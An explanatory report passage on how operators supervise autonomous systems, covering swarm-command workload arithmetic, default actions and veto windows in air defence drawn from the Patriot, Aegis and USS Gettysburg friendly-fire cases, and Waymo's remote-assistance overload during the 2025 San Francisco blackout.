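The researchers report that the commanders completed their missions, but mission completion doesn't measure how often a person would correctly identify a real target. Both commanders had also helped develop the system. They had been on the project since 2017 and typically used the interface three to eight hours a week, so their results are weak evidence of how a newly trained soldier would cope.

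### Why group orders scale and referrals don't

One person could handle far more robots here than in the laboratory experiments because the commander mostly gave orders to groups, which takes nearly the same effort however many robots there are. But judging referrals takes more effort as the number of robots grows.

Suppose a commander gives 20 group orders an hour and spends a minute on each, including checking that the robots have started. Each referral takes 24 seconds, or 0.4 minutes, as in the earlier examples. If $N$ robots each refer $r$ cases an hour, the commander's work in minutes per hour is

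$$20 + 0.4\,N\,r$$

The first term stays the same however large the swarm is. The table shows how the second grows.

| Robots | Group orders, minutes per hour | Referrals if each robot sends one every 10 minutes | Referrals if each robot sends one an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| 25 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | 20 | 120 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 240 | 40 |

If each of the 100 robots referred a case every ten minutes, the commander would have four hours of judging to do every hour. Even at one referral per robot per hour, orders and referrals together would fill all 60 minutes. To keep the commander's utilisation at 70 percent, each robot could refer a case only about once every 109 minutes. The tags in the OFFSET exercise kept $r$ close to zero, so the result supports the first term of the formula but does not test the second.

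Software could reduce the work by merging referrals from robots that see the same object. The number of referrals would then depend on how many doubtful objects are in the town, but a larger swarm would still find them sooner. Suppose there are 40 doubtful objects and 20 robots search the town in an hour. Judging the objects takes 16 minutes, which leaves the commander plenty of time for orders. If 100 robots search the town in 12 minutes, the commander still has 16 minutes of judging to do, and must fall behind, slow the search or let the software decide some of the cases.

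Group orders also keep the workload flat only while the robots carry them out. At Fort Campbell, some robots blocked each other's paths when many were launched at once. They usually resolved this themselves, but when they didn't, the commander had to nudge or redirect them.

Researchers call a swarm scale-invariant if one person can manage it whatever its size, usually because the display hides the individual robots. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that larger swarms still tend to be more demanding, and that operators often need to look at individual robots to diagnose faults. In the paper's experiments, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and named the colour of the one that vanished. People were less accurate when the swarm had just grown by eight drones than when its size hadn't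 changed. When it had just shrunk by two, they tended to report at least as high a workload as if it had been the smaller size all along. This was a simple tracking task, but it suggests that losing a few robots at a time may not reduce an operator's workload much.

### The Pentagon's orchestrator

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, the Pentagon's $100 million prize challenge, is meant to make group orders work across drones, ground vehicles and boats from different manufacturers. Breaking Defense reports that the guidance for bidders includes a sample order to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses a named line. A person or the software still has to decide whether something that crosses the line is a threat.

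The guidance also requires the software to keep working when radio links come and go, and to show operators realistically which vehicles they can reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". That would address the problem of flying blind at Fort Campbell. In the launch announcement, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) quotes Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who calls the human "the ethical decision maker" and says they must always understand what the system is doing and why. But the announcement doesn't specify whether a person must approve each target, and an operator can understand an attack without having approved it.

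The competition opened in January 2026 and was supposed to last six months, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. On 19 November the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the programme and would publish the results after the challenge ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). An official said the work would cut operators' workload. The announcement did not include workload measurements, the fleet size or rules for approving targets.

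### What recent demonstrations disclosed about targets

Some companies have said who chooses the targets. In *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, Rozouvan describes an exercise with at least 20 drones that was announced in December 2025. An operator marked four vehicles, and the drones then attacked independently. This doesn't show how long the operator took to choose the targets or what would have happened if one of the vehicles had been hard to identify.

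Accounts of the Pentagon's test in January 2026 are less clear. Auterion said that a person designated the three tanks, but the narrator of the official video said the lead drone would identify what to hit. Both could be true if the drone proposed targets and the person confirmed them, but neither Auterion nor the narrator said that this happened.

Airbus flew two drones on surveillance missions at the Berlin air show and says an operator must give final authorisation for all critical decisions, which is management by consent (Airbus, 2026). The company's example of an order is to find every surface-to-air missile system in an area and return its location and a video. If a person has to check each find, the workload will depend on how many trucks look like missile launchers. Airbus doesn't say which decisions count as critical or how many requests one operator could handle, and a flight with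 two drones couldn't have tested that limit.

In June 2026, the Israeli company Aeronautics demonstrated one operator controlling four drones. Wall's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports that one drone was conducting surveillance, one loitering, one on its way and one returning to base, so the operator probably had to watch only one camera closely. Aeronautics (2026) promises continuous control "without handovers, communication gaps or operational friction", but doesn't mention decisions about targets.

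Other European demonstrations have had the same aim. Janes describes a British one, run from a shipping container, in which one person was meant to supervise many drones. Singsit (2026) reported in December, in *Patria demonstrates AI-enabled SWARMR drone system in Finland*, that the Finnish company Patria had shown SWARMR at a closed event.

*The Army has received its first swarm drones*, from Norway's defence research institute (FFI), describes a swarm that searches an area for enemy targets. The operator chooses what the swarm should do, and the software controls how it does it. FFI's *Using drone swarms with manoeuvre units* says such a swarm is likely to detect many possible targets, and that automatic recognition is essential because nobody can watch the video from every drone. The operator could then have to decide on each target the software reports.

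Thales, the French defence company, began flight trials of its SwarmMaster system with seven drones and one operator. Wall reports in *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* that later swarms could include loitering munitions, which circle until they have a target, and software that recognises targets automatically. In *AI-Driven Swarm Control*, Thales promises to keep a human in the loop and calls the operator the guarantor of ethics, but doesn't explain how the operator would approve an attack.

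The operator might also be out of contact when a drone needs an answer. Thales' *SwarmMaster Droneteaming* advertises a data link that is deliberately not permanent, which helps protect the operator. A drone that finds a doubtful target while the link is down can't refer it until contact resumes. Until then it would take its default action, which Thales hasn't specified.

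## Air defence and what happens when no answer comes in time

A system that refers doubtful cases to a person also needs a default action for cases nobody answers in time. In air defence, who dies can depend on that default. Crews have worked with such defaults since the 1980s, and official inquiries have examined several of the crews' worst mistakes.

### Choosing a default action

Designers have five basic options.

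| Default action | What it protects | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position or hold fire | A person's chance to decide later | A real attacker gets through |
| Withdraw | The platform | It loses sight of the target |
| Keep watching | The chance of better evidence | The last moment to act passes |
| Pass the case to another operator | Human judgement | The colleague may be just as busy |
| Act | Whatever is under attack | An attack on the wrong object |

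A robotaxi that stops to wait for a remote agent holds position by default, and a drone that loses its radio link also needs a default action.

Whether a machine should ever attack by default depends on how likely the object is to be hostile and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let $p$ be the probability that the object is hostile. Attacking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{wrong}}$, where $C_{\text{wrong}}$ is the cost of a wrong engagement. Holding fire has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{missed}}$, where $C_{\text{missed}}$ is the cost of missing a real attacker. Attacking is the cheaper choice only if

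$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C_{\text{wrong}}}{C_{\text{missed}}}$$

The left side is the odds that the object is hostile. A machine should therefore attack by default only if those odds exceed the harm from a wrong engagement divided by the harm from a missed one.

These two cases are invented and count only lives lost. In the first, a ship is under attack. A missile that got through would kill 100 sailors, while shooting down a friendly jet would kill its crew of two. The ratio is 2 to 100, so if no answer comes in time, the ship should by default fire at anything with more than a 2 percent chance of being a missile. In the second, an armed drone over a town has found a truck that may carry a rocket launcher. Attacking the wrong truck would kill ten civilians. Letting a real launcher go would lead to only one death on average, because someone will probably find it again. The ratio is 10 to 1,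 so the drone should by default attack only if the chance that the truck carries a launcher is above 91 percent.

The stakes for the ship are plausible. Course slides on Patriot, an American ground-based air defence system, put the possible deaths at thousands for a missed missile and fewer than ten for a downed friendly aircraft (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2004).

The rule applies only at the last moment when acting would still help, because before then another look may resolve the doubt. The drone over the town can usually keep watching, so it may never reach that moment. The laws of war also require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, whatever the result of the calculation.

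The more overloaded the operator is, the more cases expire and get the default response. In the earlier example with a one-minute deadline, 16 percent of cases expire with 20 drones, and the same formula gives 41 percent with 40 drones and 75 percent with 100. Forty drones refer 240 cases an hour, and about 99 of them expire. If one case in ten is hostile, attacking by default means about 89 attacks an hour on harmless objects, and holding by default lets about 10 hostile ones go. The operator's skill doesn't affect either figure. With 40 drones, whoever chooses the default sets policy for two-fifths of the cases, so the choice shouldn't be left to a programmer.

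### Asking someone else first

People make more of the decisions when a system passes an unanswered case to someone else before the deadline. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, criticise systems that either decide alone or ask one person and wait. They propose planning a sequence of steps in advance. The machine might ask one person, take the decision back if no reply comes, ask somebody else, or rearrange the task to allow more time.

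They used this method in software assistants that helped a research group with meetings, presentations and lunch orders for more than six months. When it was unclear whether a user would reach a meeting on time, the assistant could ask the user or postpone the meeting. The assistants used a mathematical model to weigh the quality of each possible decision against the disruption from interrupting people and changing everyone else's plans. They often transferred a decision several times because a user hadn't responded. The researchers wrote that an earlier version with a single fixed transfer had "failed dramatically".

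Users could also forbid particular actions outright, which matters more when the system controls a weapon than when it orders lunch. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends similar methods for current AI agents, but adds that these methods must account for whether an action can be undone and whether anyone is available to answer.

Suppose the operator with 20 drones has only 30 seconds to start on each case. Cases not started by then go to a colleague, who also has 30 seconds. About 25 percent of cases would reach the colleague. If the colleague also failed to start on a quarter of those, about 6 percent of all cases would reach the default action, compared with 16 percent when one operator had the whole minute. The 6 percent figure is optimistic, because the colleague has extra work and may be overloaded at the same time as the operator.

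### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on Army air defence. Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, which is management by consent. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which is management by exception.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army fielded it in 1984 with official guidance against using automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step. The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* later counted at least 60 false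 alarms of missile attack in that war, in addition to false targets that Patriot detected. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft, and Hawley argues that the Army came out of the war complacent.

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew's equipment then sent the jet an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. No reply came, probably because the jet's IFF had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and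 they fired. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

So people did answer before the deadline, but they gave the wrong answer. The British inquiry helps explain why a minute did so little good:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq might have, and a descending jet fitted them.
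- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wide view of the airspace.
- Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms.

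The crew therefore had little to check the computer's conclusion against except the data that had produced it. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet when its flight path changed.

Commanders then changed the default. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the computers could stay in automatic mode but nothing would fire until someone had taken a second look. In April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

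In standby, the default was to hold fire, until one order changed it back to firing. The officer either didn't know the order would do this or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers that recommendation unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias.

In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Naval War College paper, quotes a pilot who was relieved that the battery had one radar fewer to target them with. A wrong engagement therefore also creates the danger that friendly pilots start to treat the battery as an enemy.

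### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success as a missile defence. In 30 days, Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board concluded that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust its software, suited heavy missile attacks but not conditions with so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles.

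That ratio matters a great deal under the rule for default actions. Suppose the computer recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. With 4,000 friendly flights for each missile, it would label four friendly flights as missiles for every actual missile, so an object with that label would have a 20 percent chance of being one. Because this is well above the invented ship's threshold of 2 percent, the ship would fire by default, and four out of five shots would be at friendly aircraft. A commander who finds that unacceptable has to improve identification or give more weight to wrong engagements when setting the threshold. Adding an operator who sees only the same radar picture wouldn't change the odds.

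Some of the Patriot officers' skills in maintaining situation awareness had also faded. The Army acknowledged this in a briefing covered by Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), and said the officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot launched no more missiles in that phase of the war, and similar restrictions still applied when Hawley wrote in 2017. The restrictions made holding fire the default for every target, which was safe mainly because Iraq had stopped launching ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission.

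The Army also added checks on decisions to fire, trained crews on incidents like those of 2003 and taught them to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reports that training did not get much longer and similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. The British inquiry led to recommendations for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

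### Automatic modes at sea

A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second, so a ship that detects one 30 kilometres away has about half a minute to respond. Aegis, the US Navy's main system for tracking and shooting down such threats, can go from detection to launch without human action. Montgomery explains that the crew programs it with "doctrine statements", if-then rules based on an object's position, speed, direction and IFF (identification friend or foe) reply.

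In practice, the Navy requires a person to approve the launch. The commanding officer normally makes that decision, and a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch can disable the launchers. Crew members Montgomery interviewed distrusted the automatic setting. They didn't fully understand how the doctrine statements would interact, and they knew that weather and coastlines can make a radar show objects that aren't there.

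Montgomery considers this caution increasingly dangerous. The paper opens with a fictional American destroyer in the South China Sea whose crew has set Aegis to wait for permission to fire. Supersonic missiles hit the ship before its interceptors can stop them.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots at threats that get past a ship's other defences. The US Navy says its automated responses are faster than human reactions (cited in Kunstmann, 2025, *Close-in Weapons Systems*). The article doesn't explain who on a ship switches the gun to automatic. Whoever does so makes the main human decision in advance, for every object that meets the gun's criteria while it is in that mode. According to *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons have accepted such guns because they work in fairly controlled conditions, shoot at munitions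 instead of people and allow a human override.

A last line of defence changes the best default for the systems in front of it. If Phalanx stopped half of the missiles that Aegis let through, each missile Aegis let through would kill 50 people on the invented ship on average, instead of 100. The probability needed to justify firing by default would then rise from about 2 percent to about 4 percent.

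### The Red Sea and the war with Iran

A person's decision to fire can be just as wrong as an automatic one. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two fellow American Super Hornet jets as they returned to an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile narrowly missed the other jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the findings of the Navy's investigation, released a year later. The cruiser's crew had mistaken a jet for an anti-ship cruise missile launched by Yemen's Houthi movement. Their IFF equipment was faulty, and the people on watch didn't know it. The ship had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the rest of its group.

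An official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, so the threat was real. But the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, according to Marine Corps Times' *five minutes of chaos how the navy shot down its own jet* (2025). A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us," yet the officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The second missile followed the first by about a minute, so a ceasefire order would have had to come within that minute to prevent it.

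The investigators called the commanding officer's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

Both kinds of mistake happened within two days during the 2026 war with Iran. On 1 March, an Iranian drone evaded the defences at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers, according to Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026). On 2 March, Kuwaiti air defences apparently shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to Abraham's *Iran war* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely.

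Neither report links the two events or says whether the Kuwaiti crews used an automatic mode. But together the events show the trade-off in choosing a default. If the crews had been more ready to hold fire, the jets might have been saved, but drones would also have got through more easily.

Friendly aircraft can also endanger each other. On 4 December 2026, an F-16 pilot had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). The military had not released its full findings at the time of the article.

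### How much a veto window is worth

Management by exception gives the operator a veto window, a period in which to object. This can prevent a mistake if the operator has information the machine lacks, such as that a friendly jet is due to land. It also makes a particular person responsible for the shot. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Montgomery points out that the meaning of "appropriate" remains unclear.

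A veto window that is too short may only record that nobody objected. Suppose an operator can discover a mistake only by asking another unit, whose reply takes a minute on average and has the same chance of arriving in each second of waiting. The table shows the largest share of mistaken attacks that a veto could then stop.

| Veto window | Chance that the reply comes in time |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 8% |
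| 15 seconds | 22% |
| 30 seconds | 39% |
| 1 minute | 63% |
| 2 minutes | 86% |

The experiments described earlier gave operators 15 or 30 seconds to object. With a five-second window, the operator would be answerable for at least 92 of every 100 mistaken attacks without having had a real chance to stop them.

Requiring approval doesn't necessarily solve this. *Meaning-less Human Control* argues that the operator's approval can in practice become a time-limited veto when an air defence system works at machine speed. The Tornado case shows that even a minute may help little if the operator has no independent information.

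Attention is another limit. After the 2003 shootdowns, an American general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Hawley still supports near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, because operators who tried to check every target could be overwhelmed.

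A veto window is worth having when the operator has a separate source of information and enough time to use it. Otherwise, responsibility belongs mainly with the person who switched on the automatic mode and the people who set its criteria. Armed forces could test a proposed window by including friendly aircraft in exercises and counting how many attacks on them crews stop. If crews veto attacks on friendly aircraft no more often than attacks on hostile ones, the window isn't helping.

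### What accident reports leave out

Inquiries are good at explaining how a mistake happened. The British report on the Tornado lists eight contributory factors, several of which nobody would have found from the radar data alone. But one accident can't show how much each factor mattered, because they all occurred together.

The rate of such mistakes is even harder to work out. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called Patriot's 2003 friendly-fire rate of 18 percent (2 of 11 engagements) unacceptable. The same two losses amount to about one for every 20,000 coalition sorties. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how often crews faced a doubtful track and made the right decision.

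The available evidence is often late or incomplete. The military took more than 20 months to release its investigation of the F/A-18 shootdown (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). The Navy removed names and punishments from the Gettysburg report. Hawley had only anecdotes about the close calls of 1991.

When a crew recognises a false track and holds fire, usually nobody investigates. The reports on the two Patriot shootdowns in 2003 could be the same whether crews had stopped twenty mistaken engagements for each one that went ahead or had stopped none. To find out how many crews stopped, an army would need a log of every object that the system classified as hostile, including those that the crew decided not to shoot.

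## Robotaxi fleets and the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 3,000 driverless cars and about 70 people on duty to answer their requests for help. Two months earlier, a power cut in San Francisco had led many of the cars to send the same request at about the same time. Some stood at intersections waiting for an answer. During the same hours, stationary Waymos held up an ambulance and two fire crews.

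### How a car refers a case

Seven companies described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, published in one collection with Interiano's *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Waymo wrote that nobody watches its cars continuously. A car's software sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even if it could confidently proceed alone. Requests from every city Waymo serves enter a pooled queue, and each goes to an available agent certified for that kind of question, such as whether the car is empty or which path to take around an obstacle. After answering, the agent can take a request from any other car.

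Waymo's agents can only advise the software, which keeps control of the car while it waits for an answer and can reject the advice. In one case, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. A more senior team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing. That team can also make a stopped car move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 it had done so only in training.

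Agents at Zoox, another robotaxi company, can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, along with the software's planned next move. Motional gives its agents access to the exterior cameras and sensors but not the cabin cameras.

The software makes the final decision in these fleets, whereas the person does in management by consent. All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, questions this because federal investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. The software can reject bad advice only when it can detect that the advice is bad, and it often refers cases to a person because it is uncertain about them.

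### One agent for 43 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports 70 agents for 3,000 cars, a ratio of 1 to 43. Participants in the laboratory experiments supervised far fewer vehicles, but they usually had to keep track of what all of them were doing, whereas Waymo's agents see a car only when it needs help.

The ratio is also rough, since some of the 3,000 cars are parked or charging at any moment. It may be out of date too, because Waymo was deploying cars to 15 American cities by August, up from six in February, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

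The number of trips is a better guide to the agents' workload. Waymo provided about 400,000 a week, or 34 for every hour an agent was on duty. If each trip produced one request that took 30 seconds to answer, agents would be busy 28 percent of the time. Both assumptions are invented, because Waymo treats the real rate of requests as a trade secret. It does say that the cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent answers, so a count of requests would exaggerate how much the cars depend on people.

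All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often people intervene. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent, but because the total number of interactions is unknown, this doesn't show whether its agents have less to do.

Most companies did disclose their latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent.

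| Company | What remote staff may do | Typical one-way latency |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Advise | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest manoeuvres | 100–140 milliseconds (500 at worst) |
| Motional | Approve or suggest paths | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Advise; as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
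| Waymo | Advise | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Advise or suggest paths | 333 milliseconds at worst |

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and a signal from there takes about 250 milliseconds to arrive. Markey's office considers the extra delay a safety risk and cites research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But it acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote advice, where the car still does its own braking and steering. Time spent in the queue matters far more, since a two-minute wait for an agent would be 480 times as long as the signal delay.

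Two companies described precautions against a long queue. Zoox monitors how busy its agents are, and when they have too much to do it can add staff, move work to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway.

### The blackout hour by hour

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, and from the city's answer, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

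| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| 5 pm | Requests rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo on the way |
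| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's emergency hotline to have that car moved |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about another Waymo, which is blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later they are still on hold |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service; city staff call again about the ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 6–8 pm | Reports to the city about stopped robotaxis reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96 percent of these ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

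Robotaxis stopped more than 1,500 times during the blackout. SFCTA and some news reports give this as the number of stalled cars, but some cars stopped several times, as a Waymo spokesperson explained to The Voice of San Francisco.

Waymo cautions that not all of these stops happened at dark signals. Some cars were stuck in traffic, yielding to another stationary vehicle or reacting to erratic drivers. The total of 1,593 therefore overstates how many long waits the dark signals caused. The 96 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because a stop that ended with the car driving on counts the same whether it lasted two minutes or forty. The stops lasted at least 53 hours in total, but Waymo declined to disclose at a city hearing in March how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company had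 also withheld the number of stops at a regulator's conference on 9 January. Waymo published that number three weeks later.

City staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. They believe they missed many more because they had more urgent work than taking notes. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes.

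### Why answers came too late

The blackout caused many cars to need human help at once for the same reason, and the simple queueing formulas leave out such bursts. Agents who usually help cars in other cities could also help in San Francisco, but even with them there wasn't enough help.

The number of dark signals doesn't fully explain why. The 7,000 crossings averaged about 11 a minute over the 11 hours from noon. Even if they had all happened in one hour, that would have been 117 a minute, and 70 agents taking 30 seconds for each could have confirmed 140 a minute. Something else must have used up the agents' time or kept requests from reaching them. Some agents were serving other cities or lacked the right certification, and there may have been fewer than 70 on duty that evening. Each answer may also have taken longer on a gridlocked street, and a car may have sent several requests at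 one intersection. Waymo hasn't published the figures needed to determine the cause.

Another possibility, which Smith labels speculation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, is that robotaxi companies lack good systems for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests when there are too many, and a poor system can make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, likewise told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

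Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an agent answers the third car in a jam, that car still can't move until the first one does, so the order of answers matters even when every request is the same. The stopped cars also added to the congestion, which probably created more doubtful cases and therefore more requests. A drone that circles while it waits doesn't have this effect on the rest of its fleet.

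The delays did much more harm because Waymo designed its cars to wait by default at a dark signal until an agent dealt with their request. This wait is short on an ordinary day. Waymo says that a car that loses its connection to the agents can drive on and find a place to pull over. A connected car with a long queue ahead of it could therefore cause more trouble than one with no connection. A time limit on waiting would have avoided this. For example, after 30 seconds without an answer, the car could have treated the signal as a four-way stop or looked for somewhere to park.

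Suspending the service was also slow to help. Waymo suspended it 55 minutes after the surge began, partly because it wanted passengers to finish their trips and partly because the power company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. The cars still had to park or drive back to their depots through the same dark streets, and reports to the city peaked in the two hours after the suspension. A fleet operator who waits until the queue is long before withdrawing vehicles will usually be too late.

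An emergency in June 2025 had already shown that the hotline could fail. Dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA. Waymo acted only after a text message from the mayor.

### One decision that covers many cars

Waymo's main remedy is to let staff mark a whole region as blacked out, so the cars send fewer requests about dark signals there.

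Suppose that on an ordinary day one traffic signal in 1,000 is out, and that a car's cameras wrongly classify one working signal in 1,000 as dark. When a signal looks dark, there is only a 50 percent chance that it is, so there is good reason to refer the case to a human. If a person tells the fleet that 90 percent of the signals in the area are out, the chance rises to 99.99 percent. That settles the doubt for every car in the area without improving the cameras or accepting a higher risk of error.

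If 300 cars each reached a dark signal every five minutes and asked about it, they would send 60 requests a minute and keep 30 agents fully occupied. One person who spent ten minutes confirming the blackout and marking the area could free all 30. However, 600 requests would arrive during those ten minutes, so the company has to notice the problem early. Waymo has therefore added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. This is a better warning than the agents' average workload, which rises only once the requests are arriving.

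Marking a district as blacked out when it still had power would spread one person's mistake to every car. In the example, half of the signals that looked dark would be working, and the cars would cross them without asking. An out-of-date mark does less harm, because even when only 10 percent of the district's signals are still out, one that looks dark has a 99 percent chance of being out.

The mark also indicates only that the power is out. During the blackout, police directed traffic at some intersections, where a car still had to interpret an officer's gestures. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 to update how they handle intersections where people are directing traffic by hand.

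Waymo told the city that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, given hotline staff more training and set up a way to prioritize problems. It did not say how many people it had added. A California law required robotaxi companies to let emergency crews reach a human operator within 30 seconds from July 2026, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The city's emergency departments also wanted their "avoid the area" messages to go straight into Waymo's software, but Waymo would not commit to this at the hearing. This would be another case of one decision covering many cars, without anyone at Waymo having to answer a call.

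### Wuhan and later trouble in San Francisco

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan, according to a police officer quoted by The Express Tribune (2026). Local police blamed a "system failure". Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that nobody was hurt, though videos showed that other vehicles had run into the back of some of the robotaxis.

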